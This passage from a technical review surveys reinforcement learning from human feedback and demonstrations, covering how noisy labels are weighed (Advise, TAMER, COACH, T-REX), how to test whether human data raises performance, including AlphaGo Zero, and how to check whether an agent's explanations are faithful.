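| Changing standards | The person praises a detour at first and criticises it later | The agent drops something it had learned, although the task is the same |

Mistaken advice is easy to miss because a badly advised agent may still improve. The harm becomes clear only when the agent is compared with one trained without advice. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made this comparison in a version of the Atari game Kangaroo without threats, where the agent could learn near-optimal play by itself. Seemingly harmless advice to go up whenever it was on a ladder made learning much worse.

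### Weighing labels by their reliability

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a way to use "right" and "wrong" labels that allows for mistakes. Their algorithm, Advise, treats a label as evidence about which action is best, not as extra reward. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. For each action in each state, it counts Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is good is then

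C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. At C = 0.6 it falls to 0.77. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so the result stays at 0.5 no matter how many arrive. The formula also handles disagreement, since five "right" labels and two "wrong" ones count the same as three "right" labels.

Advise multiplies these probabilities by a second set, which the agent estimates from the game's reward. If C is set too high, mistaken labels can outweigh what the agent has learned from reward. Suppose C is really 0.6, but the designer sets it to 0.95, and the agent receives three mistaken "right" labels for stepping left. The labels alone make the agent over 99.9% sure of that move. From reward, it estimates only a 10% chance that left is better than "use", the only other sensible action. The combined probability for left is still 99.9%. With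 C at 0.6, it would be 27%, and the agent would mostly choose "use".

Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C, the assumed probability that a label is correct, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Their synthetic oracle labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time. Setting C to 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit of the labels, while setting it to 1 sped up learning in these games. They still warn that too high a value can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At C = 1, a single wrong label rules an action out until later labels cancel it.

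They also compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards. The table gives the results for Pac-Man, as the gain over an agent that learned alone, where 1 is the most reward possible. (The published table prints the settings for the last case over a different column, but the text makes clear which figures belong to it.)

| Use of the labels | All labels right | 80% right, on half the moves | 55% right, on every move |
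|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Added to the action values | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Added to the game's reward | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Switching between human and learned policy | 0.34 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

Advise did not always gain the most, but it lost almost no performance when the labels were nearly useless, while the other methods did worse than an agent with no human input. The comparison somewhat favours Advise because it was given the true value of C, and the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels.

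In practice, nobody knows a trainer's accuracy (C) beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) had the agent learn C separately for eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. This worked better than learning without feedback or fixing C at 0.8 for everyone. Once the agent knows C, a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can reverse the labels. Labels that are usually wrong also help. At C = 0.2, three "right" labels lower the probability that an action is good to 0.02.

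Advisers can also say how sure they are. In Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With a prior probability a, it becomes the probability

P = b + a·u

If an adviser favours one of four moves with b = 0.2 and u = 0.8, and the prior is 0.25, the move gets a probability of 0.4. Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain advice substantially improves learning, and that uncertain advice given early may be more useful than certain advice given late. But u is the doubt the adviser declares, not how often the adviser is wrong, so their conclusions do not cover advice that is confidently wrong.

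Reliability estimates make part of the agent's behaviour easier to trace. In a small game, an observer can look up the labels a person gave an action and see how strongly they affect the agent's choice, but not why the person gave them.

### Matching late feedback to earlier actions

Advise applies each label to the action just performed. People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast agent has already taken another action. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions.

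TAMER ignores the game's reward. It learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback a trainer would give for action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER does not add up future feedback, because a good trainer has already considered the consequences when judging the action.

To divide the credit, TAMER uses a distribution of human reaction times. The share for an action is the probability that the delay falls within the time the action lasted:

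credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the end of the action to its start, in seconds before the feedback

For a driving task with a new action every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that human feedback was equally likely to arrive at any time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it referred to. The action in progress when the feedback arrives gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

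Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. Other learning algorithms had barely begun to learn by then, although the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Performance also depended on the trainer's skill. On the driving task, agents with the five best trainers consistently beat agents that learned from reward, while those with the five worst did slightly worse than a reward-trained agent tuned for long training.

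Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to agents that learn from images. They trained the network to minimise

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where h is the feedback and w is the probability that it refers to this action. They allowed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 actions a second, each press of the button becomes a weak label on about 76 actions. Any one label is mostly misdirected, but actions that regularly precede praise collect more of it than the rest.

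Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes to play the Atari game Bowling. Six of the agents beat their trainer's own score, and the other three matched it. An agent can therefore outplay its trainer. According to The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs*, trainers "just need to be good at judging the performance".

### What a trainer means by "good"

An agent that treats praise as ordinary reward can learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it, just as a fixed bonus beside the door can lead it to step on and off that square repeatedly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call these loops "positive circuits" and attribute them to people's tendency to give more praise than criticism. TAMER avoids them by looking only one action ahead.

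But TAMER still assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. The dog's first two runs were bad, acceptable or good, depending on the group. On the third run, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route, and workers judged its first step by whether the dog had improved. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave that step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

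MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the agent's current policy. Suppose three routes on the grid have values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.57. If the agent always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of +0.10 and receives praise. Once the agent always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −0.07 and receives criticism. TAMER would try to fit one prediction to both the praise and the criticism, but they are consistent for an algorithm that interprets feedback as relative to the current policy.

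Their algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly. After feedback f, it updates the policy's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α f e

The vector e, called an *eligibility trace*, records which changes to the weights would make recent actions more likely. At each step, COACH multiplies the old trace by λ, a number just below 1, and adds the contribution of the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. On a robot that chose 30 actions a second, ordinary feedback used λ = 0.95, so an action 20 steps further back received 36% as much credit. A special +4 reward used λ = 0.9999, so an action half a minute further back received more than 90% as much.

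A test on the robot shows how differently TAMER and COACH respond to the same praise. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. With TAMER, the robot then moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict for staying and so lowered that prediction. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

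The robot learned all five behaviours in the study with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to support. COACH also depends on trainers comparing the action with the current policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether trainers make this comparison, give reward or judge the action itself. They proved that a modified version converges for all three, which matters because a designer rarely knows which kind of feedback a new trainer will give.

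### Learning beyond a weak demonstrator

People who cannot do a task well can often still tell which of two attempts was better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward from such rankings. It trains a network to predict higher total rewards for better runs, using the same formula that language-model developers use to learn from people's choices between two responses. An agent is then trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. Suppose three clumsy runs on the grid, ranked from worst to best, end at the key, the door and the workbench. Cloning would copy the wandering in all three. A reward that fits the ranking increases along the route, so the agent has a reason to go straight to the workbench. Whether it then crafts the item depends on how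 the network extrapolates, because no run got that far.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. These demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true game scores. With demonstrations from human novices, also ranked by true score, T-REX clearly beat the best novice in three of five games.

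T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs of demonstrations being ranked in the wrong order on a simulated hopping robot. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to rank the Atari runs, the workers' majority choices were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Later methods try to avoid needing human rankings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes D-REX, which clones the demonstrator and adds noise to the clone to produce a ranking automatically. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) addresses people who know what to do but whose controls limit them. The robot learns what counts as progress from the states they pass through, so it can find faster movements than they could demonstrate.

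Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (a different Shah), assume that people aim for acceptable results and not the best possible ones. Their agent tries to beat each demonstration on several measures at once, such as how far from the pad a lunar lander touches down and how fast it turns. For measure k, the penalty is

max(0, αₖ(agent's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

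When αₖ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 if the agent lands one unit closer than the demonstrator, and zero if it lands two units closer. The agent can easily beat a poor demonstration by two units, so such demonstrations soon stop affecting training.

| Lunar lander, average score | Demonstrations from a program | Demonstrations from non-expert people |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations themselves | 113 | 173 |
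| Behaviour cloning | 164 | −75 |
| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX with hand-chosen measures | 195 | −310 |
| Shah and colleagues | 268 | 193 |

Every method did worse with human demonstrations than with the program's, even though the human ones scored higher on average. Shah and colleagues note that human demonstrations are less regular and often mix several ways of doing the task. The human test also used the continuous-control version of the game, which may explain part of the drop. Only one of five variants of their own method beat the human demonstrators, so the method is not yet reliable with human data.

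### Reducing human influence over time

Mistakes do less lasting harm if the agent relies on people less as it learns from reward. KoGuN does this by shrinking the share of its written rules on a fixed schedule. One of the methods that Griffith and colleagues compared with Advise chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + B · H(s, a)

where H is the human feedback. The weight B rises when feedback arrives and decays at every other step. The right rate of decay depends on how long the task takes to learn. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the methods that used such a weight hardly helped, because Griffith and colleagues had tuned the decay for the small one. Advise still helped without any retuning. It has no schedule, and reward takes over as the agent gathers enough evidence to outweigh the labels. Three net labels at C = 0.8 favour an action by 64 to 1, so evidence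 from reward of 1,000 to 1 against it overrules them.

Gradually relying less on advice matters more when an agent stores and reuses it, since one mistake can then affect many decisions. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026), the agent stores each piece of advice with a summary of the 16 most recent states. If the advice from the most similar past situations agrees, the agent reuses it with a probability that starts at 80% and declines. With simulated advisers that were 90% or 100% accurate, the method improved early learning compared with other ways of using advice, especially in complex tasks.

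An agent can also limit human influence to situations where it is unsure. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, a block-stacking agent asked for advice only when it was uncertain which action to choose, and it consistently earned more reward than an agent without advice. *FRESH* (2020) uses a network to predict human feedback and adds reward only where the network is confident. This removes doubtful predictions, but if a person makes the same mistake every time, the network will learn to predict that mistake confidently.

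### Random errors and human errors

Most tests of these methods use synthetic oracles that make mistakes at random, but people's mistakes follow patterns. This undermines the formula behind Advise, which assumes that the person knows the right answer and that noise sometimes corrupts the label. Under that assumption, three matching labels are independent evidence, and at C = 0.8 they make the agent 98% sure that the labelled action is best. But if the person wrongly believes that stepping left is best, the second and third labels only repeat the first, and the agent should be no more than 80% sure.

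Asking more people doesn't always help. In the T-REX study, six workers judged each pair of runs, and the researchers used the majority verdict and discarded ties. If each worker had been right 70% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time. The majority was actually right 63% to 88% of the time, which suggests that workers either guessed often or shared the same misunderstandings.

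*Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they corrected a simulated robot over about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Three labels with that reliability would give Advise a probability between 0.55 and 0.93. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance, and *ROVE* (2026) also assumes that human takeovers of humanoid robots vary in quality. RECAP's rule of tagging every correction as good looks risky in comparison, although its operators may have been more skilled.

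People's preferences can be even less reliable. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human choices between recordings contradicted the true reward in 55% and 60% of cases on two versions of a pen-manipulation task for a robot hand. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the annotators may have been judging something other than what the reward measured. When the researchers flipped labels at random on other tasks, every method that learned from preferences performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

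Synthetic oracles are a reasonable choice because they let researchers vary one fault at a time, and researchers have begun to make the simulated errors more realistic. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares a simulated teacher that is unsure only about close comparisons with one whose labels flip at random 10% or 15% of the time. Random flips also corrupt easy comparisons, producing labels that no reward function can fit. A network may detect these labels because they conflict with the rest. A consistent human misunderstanding, however, may produce labels that fit an incorrect reward function perfectly well.

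*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates teachers whose errors depend on what they are comparing. For example, a teacher may make more mistakes when two recordings look alike. These mistakes are mostly harmless if the recordings are also about equally good, but they are a serious problem if the recordings differ in one small detail that decides the task, such as whether the agent is holding a key.

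Some methods have also worked with imperfect labels whose errors were not randomly generated. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that a later study validated Advise with human trainers. *TREND* (2025) trains three networks together to filter out bad preference labels, and adds a few expert demonstrations. With labels from a vision-language model, up to 40% of which were wrong, it raised success at opening a drawer by more than 40%. A vision-language model's mistakes are probably patterned too, though the patterns may differ from a person's. The demonstrations may explain the improvement, since they don't share the labeller's mistakes and so help the networks detect bad labels.

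## Checking whether the human input raised performance

Even accurate human input may do little to improve performance. An agent that learns from written instructions often also gets demonstrations and a larger network, and either could explain a higher score. To find out whether the instructions raised the score, researchers have to train otherwise identical agents without them.

### A fair comparison

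Suppose an agent learns a grid game from reward, demonstrations and instructions, then completes 65% of crafts it has never practised. The researchers train three more versions for comparison and get these invented results:

| Training | Success on unseen crafts (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 20 |
| Reward and demonstrations | 50 |
| Reward, demonstrations and a meaningless intermediate step | 55 |
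| Reward, demonstrations and instructions | 65 |

The demonstrations add 30 points, the extra network adds 5, and the content of the instructions adds 10. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the instructions with all 45 points. *Ask Your Humans* used nearly the same design, with a baseline without language and two substitutes for the instruction generator.

The meaningless step can be filler tokens, which keep the extra computation but carry no information. It can also be an arbitrary number for each instruction, which identifies the instruction without using its words. In the robot studies, neither worked as well as real text.

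All versions also need the same computing and the same number of environment steps, including the steps used to produce the demonstrations. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compares many ways of using demonstrations, which came from an agent trained for over a million steps. If a learner needs 200,000 steps with such demonstrations and a million without them, it has not saved 800,000 steps overall, because training the demonstrator took more than a million. This matters little for ranking the methods against each other, which was the paper's aim. The paper also leaves out one combination of task and robot because the agent without demonstrations failed to learn it within a million steps. That is understandable when the measure is percentage improvement over that agent, but it removes the case where demonstrations might have helped most.

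Chance can also affect the result, because the same method can succeed with one seed and fail with another. The *seed* is the number that sets a program's random choices, including the network's starting weights. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), one method averaged 16.7% success over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. One perfect run and five complete failures would produce these figures. In that case, a team that ran only three of those seeds would have been equally likely to report 33% or 0%.

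Studies commonly run each method three times, as Bhatt and colleagues did. Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of succeeding in any run. With three runs each, there is a 22% chance that their measured success rates will differ by at least 67 percentage points. With ten runs each, the chance is about 0.3%. *XQCfD* (2026) uses ten seeds and averages the middle half of the runs, so one unusually good or bad run has little effect.

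Testing a single trained agent many times does not replace training more agents with different random seeds. *ExpertGen* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026; a different Xu from the one behind *RL Token*) tested robot policies over 1,024 attempts per task, which gives margins of error of about three percentage points or less. Those margins account only for chance variation between test attempts, so they would not show if a second training run had turned out much worse.

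### Faster learning or a higher final score

Suppose an agent without demonstrations never succeeds in its first 200,000 steps, then improves steadily to a 90% success rate at step 600,000 and stays there. With demonstrations, it climbs steadily to 90% in the first 200,000 steps. A third agent has to stay close to a mediocre clone, so it climbs just as quickly but stops at 80%.

| Training steps | No demonstrations (%) | Demonstrations (%) | Demonstrations, kept close to a clone (%) |
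|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 400,000 | 45 | 90 | 80 |
| 600,000 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

A researcher who stops at 200,000 steps will report a 90-point gain from demonstrations, but at 600,000 steps the gain is zero. At that point, the third agent scores ten points lower than the agent trained without human input.

A single summary number can hide this. Bhatt and colleagues measure the area under the learning curve and calculate

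improvement = (area with demonstrations − area without) / (area without)

Over a million steps, the area under the learning curve is 0.54 without demonstrations, 0.81 with them and 0.72 for the agent tied to the clone. These are improvements of 50% and 33%, although the agent with demonstrations ends level with the baseline and the agent tied to the clone ends below it. If training continues to ten million steps, the 50% improvement shrinks to 3%. The area is a fair measure of learning speed, but a paper that uses it should also report the final scores.

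More recorded data can shrink a gain in the same way, as LISA's lead over a flat policy shrank with more trajectories.

Faster learning may still matter, depending on how long each step takes. The 400,000 steps saved in this example would take a robot about eleven hours at ten actions a second, but only forty seconds in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case of an agent doing better without human examples comes from Go. Early versions of AlphaGo started from 100,000 games by top amateurs (Quanta Magazine, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random moves.

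Before each move, AlphaGo Zero looks ahead with a tree search. Its network supplies a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The search explores promising continuations 1,600 times and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After the game, training adjusts the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to suggest the moves that the search preferred. The second term is much like behaviour cloning, except that the demonstrator is the search, which gets stronger whenever the network does. A collection of human games stays as good as the people who played them.

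| Opponent | The opponent's human input | Result for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A network of the same design | Trained only to imitate human games | Ahead within 24 hours of training |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | Human games and handcrafted features | Won 100–0 after three days of training |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Human games and handcrafted features | Won 89–11 with a larger network, after 40 days |

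The imitating network chose the professional's move in 54.3% of positions and AlphaGo Zero's network did so in 49.0%, yet AlphaGo Zero played much better. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. Knowing which positions win is more useful than knowing what a person would play. However, the imitating network never trained on reward, so this comparison shows the limits of cloning but is weak evidence on whether human games are a bad place to start.

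The 100–0 result is hard to interpret because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately and found that one change added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating and another added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, and the design may account for much of that lead.

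AlphaGo Master is the closest to a fair control, since it used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. Its rating was 327 Elo points lower. But it also used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and fast simulated games, so the gap cannot be attributed to the human games alone. The experiments prove that a program can reach superhuman play without human games, and suggest, less firmly, that human input was limiting the earlier programs.

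Go suits this kind of training unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so its search could work out the position after any sequence of moves without error, and a program could score every finished game exactly. Silver and colleagues chose a scoring system that works even when territory is still unsettled, which the usual human systems do not handle well. Self-play also removes most of the difficulty of a sparse reward. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so the network can learn from the first game, whereas a random player on the grid almost never crafts the item.

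AlphaGo Zero also played its games quickly, finishing 4.9 million in three days. A robot that needs 30 seconds per attempt would take 4.7 years to make that many attempts, even if it never stopped for a break or a repair.

### The argument over built-in knowledge

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees AlphaGo Zero's success as part of a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is personally satisfying, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that rely on search or learning overtake these systems. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice because they compete for researchers' time and built-in knowledge makes a system harder to scale.

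Sutton's argument applies most strongly to handwritten rules, fixed lists of concepts and handcrafted features. It applies less to demonstrations, because a general learning method can use them and later depart from them. His examples also come from fields where more computing directly produced more search or more learning. More computing does not let a physical robot arm gather experience faster, unless a simulator can replace the robot.

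In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to human data in general. An agent that copies people may inherit their mistakes, and an agent rewarded by human judges cannot discover a strategy the judges do not appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring agent. According to Physics World, Silver has also argued that supplying human knowledge does not answer AI's "deepest question", which is how it can learn for itself.

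Their position allows for more human input than the slogan implies. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. They concede that agents trained only in simulators did not progress to open-ended real problems, and that a little human data may enable a lot of independent learning.

The argument also bears on explainability. Sutton thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe the contents of minds. Silver and Sutton add that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for an agent's reasoning, and that agents could find more efficient ones on their own. If they are right, an agent restricted to readable sentences or named concepts will eventually perform worse than one whose reasoning nobody can read, and the gains in explainability and performance that Qing and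 colleagues claim will no longer come together. R1-Zero is weak evidence for this, since it reasoned less readably than R1 but did better on science questions.

By contrast, the case for human input is strongest where an agent cannot easily learn by exploring. Bhatt and colleagues point out that learning from scratch on a real robot is slow and costly, and that random movements can be unsafe. Simulation removes the danger, but the agent may still fail to find the reward. In *ExpertGen*, Xu and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel and rewarded them only for finishing the task. Without demonstrations, success was between 0% and 1.5% on all eight tasks. For putting an object into a closed drawer, reward alone gave 0% and cloning the demonstrations gave 0.5%, while reinforcement learning that started from the clone reached 80.7%. Programs produced these demonstrations, so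 the result supports using demonstrations in general, not human ones in particular. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), even a large pre-trained robot model's success stayed near zero after several million steps unless it had first trained on demonstrations of the task.

In some tasks, success also depends on people understanding and cooperating with the agent. This is true of playing Diplomacy or being a teammate in *Honor of Kings*, but not of Go, where a program can win whether or not its opponent understands its moves. When a task depends on people in this way, human data helps define success, and more self-play cannot replace that data.

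### Changing the amount of human data

The most direct test is to keep the reinforcement learning the same and vary the number of demonstrations given beforehand. In *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), agents received 1, 5, 10 or 50 demonstrations. One was enough to solve the task under a sparse reward, and more only made learning faster. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot model whose success rate rose from 4% to 97% after a single demonstration followed by reinforcement learning.

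The benefit of adding demonstrations doesn't always level off so soon. In *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (2025), more demonstrations generally kept improving both RLPD and a newer method on two robot tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) also found that more demonstrations improved final performance. The paper acknowledges that a larger set is more likely to contain a good demonstration for each task, so better demonstrations may explain part of the gain.

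Past some point, practice helps more than further demonstrations. *HOIST* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to position hanging loads from 50 demonstrations, then added either 30 more demonstrations or 30 practice attempts with reward. In simulation, the position error fell from 22.4 cm to 18.6 cm with the added demonstrations and to 6.3 cm with practice. On the real robot, it fell from 9.3 cm to 8.6 cm with the added demonstrations and to 6.4 cm with practice, though the error in the load's angle roughly doubled in both cases. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that imitation stopped improving at about 16,000 trajectories. Reinforcement learning then did about as well as imitation on the training tasks and 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables.

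Language models provide the clearest cases in which gains from imitation disappear or reverse after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) varied the worked solutions that models learned to imitate before identical reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over seven maths benchmarks. Stronger models, not people, wrote the solutions. Adding more solutions kept raising a Mistral model's score after reinforcement learning, but raised a Qwen3 model's score only before it. When Qwen3 trained repeatedly on the same solutions, its final score fell. For Llama 3, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score afterwards, so a good score at that stage is a poor reason to keep collecting examples.

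Part of the difference is probably due to how often a model already succeeds, since GRPO needs at least one right response to a question to learn from it. A model that is right 0.1% of the time produces at least one right response in 16 attempts on only 1.6% of questions. If examples raise its accuracy to 10%, that share rises to 81%. A stronger model that improves from 10% to 30% gains far less, because its share rises only from 81% to nearly 100%. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives much the same explanation for its finding that worked examples helped weak models most, while stronger models gained more from reinforcement learning.

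Too much copying can also reduce what reinforcement learning adds. If a model has memorised one way of answering, its 16 responses will be nearly identical, and GRPO needs differences between them. In *EvoLM* (2025), performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked after two to four passes through 100,000 examples and then declined, and reinforcement learning added less to the overtrained models. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), reinforcement learning failed without any worked examples to start from, but it also could not restore performance under changed rules once a model had badly overfitted to those examples.

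## Checking whether the explanation is true and useful

Adding up an agent's rewards measures its performance, but testing its explanations takes a different kind of experiment. If the agent on the grid outputs "fetch the key" and the phrase has nothing to do with its next move, the explanation lacks fidelity. If the phrase does affect the move but doesn't help people predict it, the explanation lacks simulatability. Even when people can predict the agent well, the explanation may not help them find a fault or decide when to let the agent work alone.

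An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A printout of every weight in a network describes exactly what determines the action, but nobody can use it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained an agent for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man that took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Anyone could quickly learn to predict that agent's actions without learning why it took them.

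### Changing the explanation and watching the agent

To test fidelity, researchers can change the explanation and leave everything else alone. Suppose the item on the grid needs both a key and a log, which the agent can collect in either order. The test then has four steps:

1. Save 100 moments at which the agent outputs "fetch the key" and the log lies in a different direction.
2. Restart from each moment with the agent's own phrase, and record where it goes over the next five moves.
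3. Restart again, but replace the phrase with "fetch the log".
4. Compare how often the agent heads for the log:

effect = P(heads for log | "fetch the log") − P(heads for log | "fetch the key")

If the agent heads for the log in 10 of 100 trials with its own phrase and in 70 of 100 with the replacement, the effect is 60 percentage points. If the count stays at 10 with the replacement, the phrase isn't influencing the agent's choice, however well it matched the moves in normal play.

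Replacing the agent's phrase with a paraphrase such as "get the key" should not change its route. If the route changes, the policy is responding to the wording rather than the meaning. Any replacement phrase has to be one the agent might have produced at that moment, because a network may behave unpredictably on input unlike its training data. Researchers can also keep the phrase and move something it doesn't mention, such as a hazard. If the agent then changes course, it is acting partly on information missing from its explanation. That may be the right thing to do, but a reader needs to know about it.

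Garg and colleagues ran a version of this test by keeping LISA's policy on one skill code. Intervention tests on language models change the prompt instead.

To check a decision tree that imitates a network, researchers usually report how often the two choose the same action, but this figure can be misleading. For one Lunar Lander agent, Qian and colleagues found that a tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree's return was 45.6% of the network's, and the regression's was 198.4%. The agreement rate weights every state equally, while a safe landing probably depends on a few of them. A surrogate with twice the agent's return also describes that agent poorly, even if it would be the better one to deploy.

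Agreement also doesn't show that a decision tree and an agent choose actions for the same reasons. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues' agent relied on the opponent's paddle. A tree based on the ball could have agreed with the agent almost perfectly until someone hid the paddle.

### Evidence that can support a false explanation

The studies supporting the claim about human knowledge rely largely on weaker evidence: word counts in LISA, printed examples in *Ask Your Humans* and players' ratings in MCC. Such evidence can look good even when the explanation is false.

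A word cloud shows which words most often accompany a skill code, with the most common words in the largest type. If the log is nearly always on the left in the training data, a code that makes the agent go left will mostly accompany instructions about logs, so the cloud will show "log" in large letters even though the code has nothing to do with logs. Only a board with the log on the right would show whether the code sends the agent left or towards the log.

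Selected examples are even weaker evidence. If a phrase matches the agent's next moves by coincidence in 60% of runs, 100 runs will contain about 60 convincing examples. Even three runs picked at random would all match 22% of the time. A match rate over a large random sample is much less likely to be luck if it is well above the rate when phrases are shuffled between runs.

Training on human input makes an explanation's resemblance to human reasons less informative about whether it is true, though this resemblance is the most tempting evidence to accept. A reader who finds "fetch the key" sensible has judged it a good reason to move, but hasn't checked whether it was the agent's reason. An instruction generator trained on people's words learns to write what a person would have written in that state, so its text will sound human whether or not the policy uses it.

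### Saliency maps as hypotheses

Saliency maps invite the same mistake, because people readily come up with reasons why the agent "looks" at a highlighted object. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence, spread across 11 of the papers. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

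Atrey and colleagues propose that a claim based on a saliency map should state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then change the game itself and check whether the highlighting changes as it should if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues did this for agents playing Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games whose internal state they could edit.

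In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Opening a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The map highlighted the tunnel, but the strength of the highlighting also depended on location. It grew weaker when the researchers shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. If agents learn to aim at the tunnel, as is popularly believed, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel in both cases.

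In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, randomised it or kept resetting it to zero. These changes reduced the agent's return by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the highlighting followed nearly the same pattern throughout. The maps highlighted something that affected play, but did not show how it affected play.

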